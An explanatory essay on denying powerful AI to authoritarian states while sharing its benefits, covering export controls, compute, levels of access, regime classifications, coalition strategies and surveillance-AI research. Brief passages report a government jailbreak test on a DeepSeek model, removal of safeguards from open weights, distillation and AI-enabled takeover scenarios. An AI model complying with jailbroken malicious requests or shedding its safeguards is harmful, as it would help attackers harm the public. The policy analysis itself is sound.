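# Denying authoritarian states the advantages of powerful AI without creating a democratic monopoly of access

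## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Strategic denial means withholding artificial intelligence (AI) or its inputs from a state to limit that state's power. Its main tool is the export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The United States uses export controls to restrict China's supply of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Benefit sharing means deliberately giving other countries AI products, access, computing power or income that they would not otherwise get. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both say they support it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles, and that a US partnership has pledged $100 million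 to help developing countries build up and use AI.

A government can deny powerful AI to authoritarian states while sharing it with others, but much of the difficulty lies in doing both. Measures that keep an authoritarian rival from gaining military dominance or permanent means of repression may also leave the rest of the world dependent on whoever holds the technology.

### A concrete case

Suppose that a democratic government has jurisdiction over the only AI system able to design drugs for many untreated diseases. The system's knowledge of proteins and pathogens also makes it good at designing biological weapons. Three countries ask for access: a treaty ally, a poor democracy with a heavy burden of infectious disease and few laboratories, and an authoritarian rival with a large army and several million cancer patients. If the government refuses them all, people will die of diseases that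 the system could have helped to cure. If it agrees to all three requests, the rival will be able to use the system to design biological weapons. The government could compromise by allowing only the drugs to be sold, but then it, or the company that built the system, would decide which diseases to work on and what to charge for the drugs.

The example is only slightly simplified. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei expects AI to yield drug candidates for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully, and warns that biological dangers may soon follow the hacking dangers that AI models already pose. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company that has already faced a smaller version of the choice. Its model Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the model helped developers of the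 Firefox web browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same ability to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, so a company rather than a government decided who got access first.

### Compute, weights and chips

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts in most intellectual work and that its owner can run in very many copies. Amodei calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay imagines 100 million of them, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to general science and so on. The owner decides how to assign them, and nothing in the system reserves a share for medicine. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it meets the definition of powerful AI.

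Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by passing vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but estimates that a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen. Most compute nonetheless goes into running models, because so many people use them at once. The weights determine how capable each copy is, while the number of copies someone can run depends on how many chips they have. A thief with stolen weights and a few dozen chips could therefore run one expert, but would need data centres to run the whole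 "country".

Of all the inputs to AI, chips are the easiest to restrict. Sastry and colleagues, a group that included several OpenAI employees, give four reasons:

- Large clusters are detectable. They fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of households.
- Chips are excludable. Whoever possesses one can disconnect everybody else, and two users cannot draw on the same capacity at the same moment. Data and algorithms, once public, copy at almost no cost; in the 1970s the US government tried to restrict an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed.
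- Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and measure their speed. Talent resists any such measurement.
- A handful of companies dominate supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

The paper rates compute "high" on all four counts and gives no other input a single "high". It also describes gaps in compute controls. An operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images of the building do not show what the chips inside are doing. Some specialised military systems need so little compute that chip controls would miss them. The ease of restricting compute also does not settle whether a government should restrict it, and the paper lists the centralisation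 of power among the risks of doing so.

### Five levels of sharing

A government that leads in AI can share or withhold it at five levels: finished products, hosted access, model weights, chips, and chipmaking equipment. As a rough rule, each gives the recipient more independence than the one before.

Finished products are things AI has helped make, such as a drug, a vaccine or a flood forecast. A recipient can treat patients with the drug and gains almost nothing it could turn into a weapon, but it also gains no say over what is developed next. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers in poorer countries may be more eager than foreign ones to work on regional diseases and local farming, but finished products don't give those developers the tools to do that work.

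Hosted access means use of a model that stays on its owner's servers. A hospital, for example, can send the model a question over the internet and receive an answer, and local programmers can build their own services on top of it. Recipients can use the model for any task the owner permits, including many the owner never thought of. The owner can meter and monitor use, refuse particular requests or cut the customer off. Many people cannot get or afford hosted access. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and Dennis and colleagues estimate that in early 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. The owner's control is also incomplete, because a customer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without ever obtaining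 the stronger model's weights.

Whoever holds a model's weights can use the model without its owner. They can run it on their own machines, retrain it for a local language or a weapons programme, and remove its safeguards, but the weights don't give them access to later models. An owner might give the weights to one trusted government or have them stolen. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the owner cannot withdraw access afterwards. This permanence appeals to countries that fear a foreign supplier could cut off their access, and India's national AI programme builds local applications on openly available models. Anthropic stresses that once weights are released, anyone can remove the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company sells hosted access and competes with open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument,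 but the technical point is sound.

Chips let the recipient train its own models and run as many copies of any model whose weights it holds as the chips allow. They are the most flexible thing to share, but also the hardest to share safely, because the same chips can support cancer research and missile development equally well. They are of limited use to a country without engineers and data. Renting out computing power is an intermediate option. As Dennis and colleagues point out, a cloud provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access, but while customers have access, they may train models without the provider noticing.

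Chipmaking equipment lets the recipient produce chips and, in time, stop depending on other suppliers. Few countries could use it, because making advanced chips takes a great deal of capital and experience. Dennis and colleagues think it is viable only where advanced manufacturing already exists; elsewhere, packaging chips or running data centres is a more realistic way to enter the industry. The equipment is therefore worth very little to the poor democracy in the example but a great deal to an industrial power such as China. The machines need servicing, which gives the supplier some leverage after the sale, and Anthropic wants controls to cover maintenance too. Under Amodei's coalition strategy, democracies would share chips and equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries.

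### Capability and benefit, state and people

A military capability is something a state can do to others with AI, such as designing a pathogen or steering a swarm of drones. A civilian benefit is an improvement in somebody's life. Shipping drugs delivers the benefit with hardly any of the capability, while shipping chips delivers both, in proportions the recipient chooses. With hosted access, the balance between the two depends on how reliably the system's owner can tell questions about vaccines from questions about weapons.

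In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The claim is clearest when a technology, such as a medicine, is the only way to secure a human right. But human rights also limit what anyone may do with a technology, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would restrict AI that enables more extensive surveillance by authoritarian states. Because a claim to benefit from a system is not a claim to possess it, cancer patients in an authoritarian state may be owed a drug designed by an AI system while their government is owed no access to the system itself.

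The line between benefits and capabilities is hard to draw in practice. Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of economic as well as military power, and a state that grows rich on imported AI services can spend the proceeds on its army. If denial is read strictly, almost any large benefit therefore counts as a capability. This objection applies less to drugs than to factory automation, so drugs are the easiest case and a poor guide to the harder ones.

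Denying a state the advantages of AI is also different from denying them to the people it rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh assign the claim to benefit to individuals. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on China but writes that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party and that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. But a ban on selling chips to a country affects its hospitals as well as its army. Sharing benefits with a population is also difficult, because the goods often have to pass through its government, which may keep them or reserve them for its supporters.

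### Which states are authoritarian

Regimes of the World is a standard classification of political systems, published by the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg and based on judgments by thousands of country experts. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* describes its four types. In a closed autocracy, citizens lack multi-party elections for the chief executive, the legislature, or both. An electoral autocracy holds multi-party elections for both, but without the freedoms of association or expression that would make them free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy also has individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. Under this classification, both kinds of autocracy are authoritarian states.

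That definition covers most of the world's people. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of the world's population living in the autocracies. Saudi Arabia is a closed autocracy, like China. India, Hungary, Türkiye and the Philippines are electoral autocracies, although Hungary belongs to the European Union and Türkiye to NATO. Indonesia and Mexico are also classed as autocracies, but they are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could account for their classification.

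The United States, the presumed leader of the democratic side, is also hard to classify. V-Dem scored it 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025 on its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The 2025 score placed it 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral democracy and no longer as a liberal one, though Nord and colleagues found the electoral components of its democracy stable.

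The classification applies a cutoff to a continuous score, so a small change can move a country from one category to another. Our World in Data gives the example of Zambia, which the classification at one point moved from autocracy to democracy in 2005 because its score had risen from 0.49 to just above the 0.5 threshold. A government that tied access to powerful AI to such a list could grant or withdraw a country's access because of a change of a hundredth of a point. People who argue for denying access tend to consider a country's power as well as its regime type. Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party partly because of its record of repression and partly because China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to reach the frontier of AI.

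### Three monopolies of access

A monopoly of access exists when one bloc, state or company decides who may use the most capable AI. Who can object to the decision depends on which of the three holds the monopoly.

Advanced chips come closest to being a monopoly held by a bloc. No country controls the whole supply chain, so the United States has had to coordinate its restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These partners can influence the restrictions by being slow to cooperate, but countries outside the arrangement have no say in them.

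A single state within the bloc may also hold the monopoly, leaving its allies dependent on it for access. In the 2028 scenario that Anthropic hopes for, a few laboratories lead at the frontier, all based in the United States. The Netherlands could then supply the indispensable lithography machines and still need the US government's goodwill to use the best models.

A company holds the monopoly when it owns the leading model and chooses who can use it, as Anthropic did on a limited scale with Mythos Preview. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the much older example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and children it could have saved died. Forceps spread only after Jan Palfijn, who had independently invented a similar device,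 published the details in 1723. Forceps had no military use, so the family's motive was clearly commercial. A company that withholds a model useful to both doctors and attackers may have both a good security reason and a good commercial reason, and outsiders will struggle to tell which weighs more. Amodei, who heads one of the few companies in that position, writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

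As of December 2026, nobody has a complete monopoly on powerful AI. American companies offer the strongest public models and may have stronger ones in private. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the public frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. For now, anyone with enough chips can, without asking permission, run a model about as good as the best one publicly available at the start of September. A three-month delay matters little in developing a drug that will spend seven or eight years with regulators, the typical time Amodei gives, but it may matter a great deal to someone racing to find a software flaw before defenders fix it.

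## The case for a democratic lead and the coalition meant to hold it

Advocates of a democratic lead want to widen that gap of a few months and then hold it open. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever holds it decisive military and economic power.
2. Authoritarian rulers would use that power to conquer other countries or to make repression at home permanent.
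3. Democracies are more accountable for how they use power.
4. Democracies should therefore reach powerful AI first and restrict their rivals' access to it.

Amodei has developed the argument in three essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). His company, Anthropic, published its own version, *2028*, in May 2026. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and competes with the Chinese laboratories that the strategy would hold back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until April 2024, makes a blunter case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), chiefly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He now runs an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

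### Would powerful AI be decisive?

Amodei writes that a nation with powerful AI could have the kind of advantage over one three years behind that Second World War Marines would have over medieval swordsmen. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in troops or tanks, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

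Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on how much AI would speed up military progress. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each calendar year would then bring at least ten years of progress, and a lead of two or three years would equal the military gap of 1991. If AI only tripled the pace of military progress, a two-year lead would equal six years of progress, and the Gulf War would be a poor guide.

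To benefit from faster research, a state also has to test the new weapons, manufacture them and train forces to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over the factories as well, though he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress. Amodei expects many of the social consequences of powerful AI to arrive a few years after the technology. The delay should be shortest for weapons that are software. Anthropic thinks that within weeks a state could deploy a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms. This is easier to believe for hacking, given what Mythos Preview can do, than for drone swarms, because nobody has yet built a drone army.

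Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would keep a country safe if it fell far behind in AI. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect a launch. One country might also take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which to threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner goes further and thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces without heavy losses. Neither can show that any of this is feasible. Amodei admits that it may not be, but says the stakes are too high to take the chance. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't settle how much to sacrifice for them.

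How long a lead would last matters as much as how large it is. Amodei fears a loop in which each generation of AI designs the next and nobody can catch the leader. So far, leaders' advantages have spread to rivals. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models, and it expects compute to matter more once AI does more of the research. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects the claim that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon and make its country of origin an untouchable hegemon. This objection weakens Aschenbrenner's confident prediction more than Amodei's argument, which requires only a serious possibility of such dominance.

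### What authoritarian rulers would do with it

The evidence that an authoritarian state would attempt conquest is thin and mostly inferred from the regime's record. Aschenbrenner points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of a free Hong Kong and Beijing's aims towards Taiwan. He admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. The argument concerns very few governments. Amodei considers China the main concern, for much the same reasons as Anthropic. Some other autocracies host large data centres, often built by firms from democracies, and could seize them. He considers this a smaller danger because running a model does not enable a government to build a better one.

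The case about repression rests on a definite mechanism. A ruler who wants to silence dissidents needs people to watch, arrest and guard them, and there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. AI could do the work instead. Amodei describes four tools:

- Fully autonomous weapons could defeat foreign armies and also follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance systems could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so openly.
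- AI companions could get to know people over years and shape their opinions.
- A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on strategy, including how best to use everything above.

Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic army and police force obedient to one leader would remove the threat of coups and popular revolts. A dictatorship with these tools, unlike any before it, might be permanent.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

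Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested a small-scale version of this mechanism in *AI-tocracy*. They examined whether Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest and whether the purchases work. They gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched these by prefecture with AI purchases by police and other public security agencies. They found the purchases by searching almost three million government contracts.

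Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some third factor, such as rapid local growth, might have driven both, so the economists turned to the weather, which affects whether people gather on a given day. When unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local thunder and rain helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Counting only the unrest predicted this way, the economists found a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

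It is harder to tell whether the AI suppresses unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures with different amounts of AI already in place responded to weather that favours unrest. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect of that weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference. That weakens one rival explanation, that places with modern, well-run local governments simply have less unrest. But the main estimate is imprecise, and in its basic form it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the customary 5 per cent.

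Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that AI frees rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. That dependence was reduced but far from ended, because officers still had to arrest the people the software identified.

Repression in turn helped the AI industry grow. Within two years of winning a security contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm's chance of starting to export tripled. So part of China's AI sector has grown on police demand and government data, and export controls restrict neither. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly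 on AI, at least "yet", or that repression explains most of its AI industry's success.

### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, closely followed by the United States with 215. Relative to its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

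Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies were not, and there was no similar increase in purchases from American suppliers.

Anthropic writes in *2028* that China's exports of these technologies have enabled autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent more effectively. The trade data are consistent with that but do not establish it. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Only 1 of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter importers. But Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. The same pattern appears in purchases of Chinese arms. Beraja and colleagues also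 found a decline of similar size where such governments had imported American surveillance AI during unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

China has competitors in this market. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. Nearly two-thirds were with suppliers from other countries, which include Germany and Israel. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced policies that restricted such sales. A coalition that wanted to keep surveillance AI away from autocrats would have to restrain its own members' companies as well as China's.

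### From facial recognition to powerful AI

The data in both studies end by 2021, before the current generation of AI, and facial recognition is a narrow tool that matches a face to a record. Powerful AI could interpret what people say, plan a crackdown and perhaps direct the machines that carry it out.

The findings about motive probably carry over to powerful AI. Governments facing unrest bought the tool available to them, along with the cameras and desk staff that made it more useful, and there is little reason to think they would refuse a better one. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Weakening the link between weather and protest by a quarter is far short of permanent rule, and nobody can extrapolate from one to the other. Powerful AI could have a far greater effect, or a smaller one if citizens had powerful AI of their own. In 2024 Amodei imagined every dissident carrying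 a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and being coached by it through channels that no dictator could block. By January 2026 he was warning that people under autocratic rule would not have powerful AI to defend themselves with. Which outcome occurs depends a good deal on who supplies AI to whom, so the evidence on police purchases cannot settle the question.

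The studies offer no evidence about conquest. They also give little support for using chip controls to reduce today's repression, because China already makes facial-recognition systems and sells them worldwide. The controls could at best keep the next, more capable tools from the same users.

### Are democracies more accountable?

Aschenbrenner trusts democracy because it can discover its mistakes and correct them, which he values because he says he doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with superintelligence could make one set of values permanent. The export study gives some support to his trust in democracy. Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI.

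Anthropic also compares safety practices, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When a US government testing centre used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The difference between companies is large, but it is weaker evidence about political systems because, as Amodei pointed out in January 2026, nothing required American companies to keep the filters that block help with biological weapons. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws requiring more openness about safety, with Anthropic's support.

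Accountability can also fail, and Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second on his list of threats, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies and AI companies such as his own. Democracies have safeguards that normally keep their armies and intelligence services from turning on the population. AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards, and he notes that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. V-Dem has downgraded the United States, so the worry extends to the coalition's presumed leader. Because a technological lead can outlast the government that built it, an American leader who escaped the control of courts and elections would inherit the frontier models too.

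Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He would allow, under close oversight, autonomous weapons and AI systems that plan strategy, because democracies may need them to resist attack. He mainly fears that these could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

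The June essay turns the rule into proposals for American law:

- Congress would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.
- It would also stop the government from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, a practice that lets agencies avoid the usual limits on surveillance.
- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch.
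- Anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These limits answer the objection only if they take effect before the power they are meant to restrain exists, and Amodei's own account of lawmaking makes that doubtful. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. The chip restrictions he favours are already partly in force, while the safeguards are still ideas. Those safeguards would also mainly protect a democracy's own population. Abroad, he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and the people affected would have no vote on how this was done. These problems don't make the Chinese Communist Party a safer leader, but they mean the premise supports a democratic lead only under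 legal limits that do not yet exist.

### From the entente to the coalition

In 2024 Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one. It would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a growing group of countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. The offer could be substantial, since Amodei thought that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal uses the same precedent. If all went well, the result would be an "eternal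 1991", a world in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Fifteen months later, *The Adolescence of Technology* put more weight on pressure and almost dropped the offer of shared benefits. The essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced as a sequel to the first, sets out five defences against the use of AI to seize power, none of which is to share benefits. The first is to sell no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company made the casings. The others are to equip democracies with AI, limit what they do with it, build an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and watch AI companies closely. A coalition with predominant AI would "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. Amodei also argues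 that a lead would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

The carrot returned in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the coalition six goals:

- **Supply chain:** members share chips and chipmaking equipment and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- **Risk:** they adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and their police and intelligence services cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to make biological weapons.
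- **Benefits:** they spread AI's economic gains faster within the coalition, for example by harmonising the approval of medicines, and coordinate efforts to bring benefits to developing countries.
- **Defence:** they protect one another with AI and from adversaries' AI, and make sure that together they produce enough cyberdefences and drones.
- **Repression:** they reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States.
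- **Employment:** they support one another's economies if AI causes job losses that spread across borders.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Like-minded democracies would join first, and others could follow once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Ideally the whole world would join, which changes the purpose of the lead. An "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay ahead permanently, requires some countries to stay behind, but a coalition that included China would have no reason to keep chips from it. As long as China stays out, however, the two plans look much the same to China.

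The strength of the argument for the coalition depends on what the coalition is supposed to prevent. Staying ahead may be enough to deter conquest, but it does not by itself stop repression inside a rival state. Amodei himself describes a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have strong AI, none can overpower the others, and each represses its own people. A lead would prevent this only if it kept powerful AI away from autocrats altogether, or gave democracies enough leverage to make autocrats give up its worst uses.

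### Anthropic's two scenarios and Aschenbrenner's alliance

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios. In the one the company hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the gap is growing. In the one it fears, Chinese models trail by only a few months, China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries. Anthropic thinks policy will determine which happens. It wants the United States to close gaps in its export controls, stop distillation by Chinese laboratories and promote American AI abroad. It is optimistic because of America's advantage in compute. It cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and another in which tighter controls leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

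Even the good scenario only delays Chinese access. Anthropic estimates that what an American laboratory releases in 2028 would have a Chinese equivalent in 2029 or 2030. The Chinese government would then get its tools of automated repression a year or two late, unless democracies had used what Anthropic calls "breathing room" to change that government's behaviour or extend their lead.

The size of the lead is another difficulty for the argument for denial. If a lead of 12 to 24 months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, an American lead would give the United States the power to disarm China, and Beijing has strong reason to resist that. If it is not decisive, a Chinese lead of the same length would be less dangerous than the argument assumes. Anthropic takes a middle position, describing a contest with no finish line in which an American advantage deters aggression. This is more plausible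 than a race with one winner, but it weakens the claim that the next two years will decide the outcome.

In Anthropic's plan, exports replace the incentive proposed for other countries in 2024. Anthropic wants governments and companies around the world to adopt American chips and models, and argues that locking in American infrastructure now would deny Chinese suppliers a foothold. It warns that Chinese data centres would give the Party influence over the countries that rely on them. It calls American technology, which it sells, "trusted", and does not consider that American data centres might give Washington the same kind of influence. In an essay a month later, Amodei criticised the instinct to treat AI as an instrument of trade policy and spread American technology around the world, arguing that AI changes the whole strategic landscape. Both texts support chip controls, but to persuade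 other countries to sign up, the paper mostly offers a product, while the essay offers a share of the benefits and a place in an alliance.

Aschenbrenner's version is the most military. He regards a safety treaty between rivals as fanciful while the race is close, because either side could break it and rush to build superintelligence. He proposes instead that the United States lead an alliance of democracies and use its advantage to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He had less faith in chip controls than Anthropic has. In 2024 he thought China could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms, so he urged American laboratories to improve their security at once. The compute figures Anthropic cites suggest he underrated the chip bottleneck, though its complaints about distillation suggest he was right to expect leaks.

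Other writers don't think these dangers justify a policy of denial. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, argues that a cooperative strategy towards China would serve the United States better than an adversarial one. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power* proposes sharing the benefits of the most capable systems, and even some of the power over them, with rival nations. These critics can also argue that if powerful AI is as decisive as advocates of denial such as Amodei and Aschenbrenner believe, that is a reason to keep any single state from holding it alone, as well as a reason to keep it from an authoritarian state.

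### What a rival would gain by changing course

In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed offering rivals the same deal as everyone else. They would give up competing with democracies, and in return they would receive all the benefits of powerful AI and avoid fighting a superior foe. But he also foresaw democracies using their AI to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block or monitor. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, in the Journal of Political Risk, interprets the plan as a sweetener to stop autocracies competing, followed by the use of the same technology to defeat their censorship and help democratise their societies. Citizens of these states might gain a great deal, but the ruling party would decide whether to accept, and by accepting it would give up its best means of defence and then face an effort to loosen its hold on power.

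Amodei offers rivals less in the January 2026 essay. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He also raises a stronger version of his position, in which autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who took that as the coalition's aim would conclude that no change of policy could satisfy the coalition.

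By June, the proposal offered states membership based on their conduct. In principle, an autocracy could join without changing its form of government if it rejected AI-powered repression and adopted the required safeguards. But the American models for those safeguards include courts that can restrain the state's autonomous weapons and citizens' access to AI as good as the government's. A one-party state that adopted these would be well on its way to giving up one-party rule.

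Anthropic offers talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. *2028* also describes the leverage the United States would gain over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but it names no chips, models or medicines that China would receive for cooperating.

The exchange in Aschenbrenner's nuclear precedent was more definite. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accepted a nonproliferation regime that ultimately rested on American military power. Countries did not have to become democracies to take part, and many autocracies did. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so China never had to give up its arsenal. An AI version on Aschenbrenner's terms would place it among the countries that go without.

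## Who has a moral claim to AI's benefits, including people under authoritarian rule

If China goes without powerful AI, about 1.4 billion people go without it too, few of whom had any say in who governs them. The argument for a democratic lead concerns what their rulers might do with the technology. If the people have a claim to the medicines and other benefits of AI, a democracy that restricts their government's access to it still has duties to them.

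### The claim that technology belongs to the world

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that advanced technologies belong to the world and that everyone is owed some material benefit from them. A technology counts as advanced if it changes many aspects of life and could do enormous good, as electricity did and as AI may. A material benefit is something a person can actually use, so a free diagnostic website provides none to a sick person without an internet connection.

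The claim is more modest than it sounds. Inventors may earn more than anyone else, as long as they don't keep all the benefits. A say in governing the technology is a separate matter. The claim is also *pro tanto*, meaning it has real weight but stronger considerations can override it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits. The paper allows that ordinary sales at affordable prices may sometimes be enough, which would suit an AI company.

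### Five arguments and their weak points

The most urgent argument comes from human rights. People have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure one of these goods, the right extends to that technology. The main objection is that the argument no longer applies once everyone has enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede this, but about one person in ten still lives on less than $3 a day. They also accept that few rights depend on AI yet. The objection hardly matters in the dispute over denying AI to authoritarian states, because the hardest cases concern drugs and diagnoses, which are clearly basic goods.

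It is less obvious who must meet these claims. Each state is traditionally responsible for protecting its own residents' rights, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a state fails, the duty passes to whoever has the capacity to help. The claims of people under authoritarian rule depend heavily on this argument, since their own government may have neglected them on purpose. Their rights are also a reason to restrict the sale of surveillance systems to autocrats, because doing so protects the freedom of conscience and assembly of the people who would be watched.

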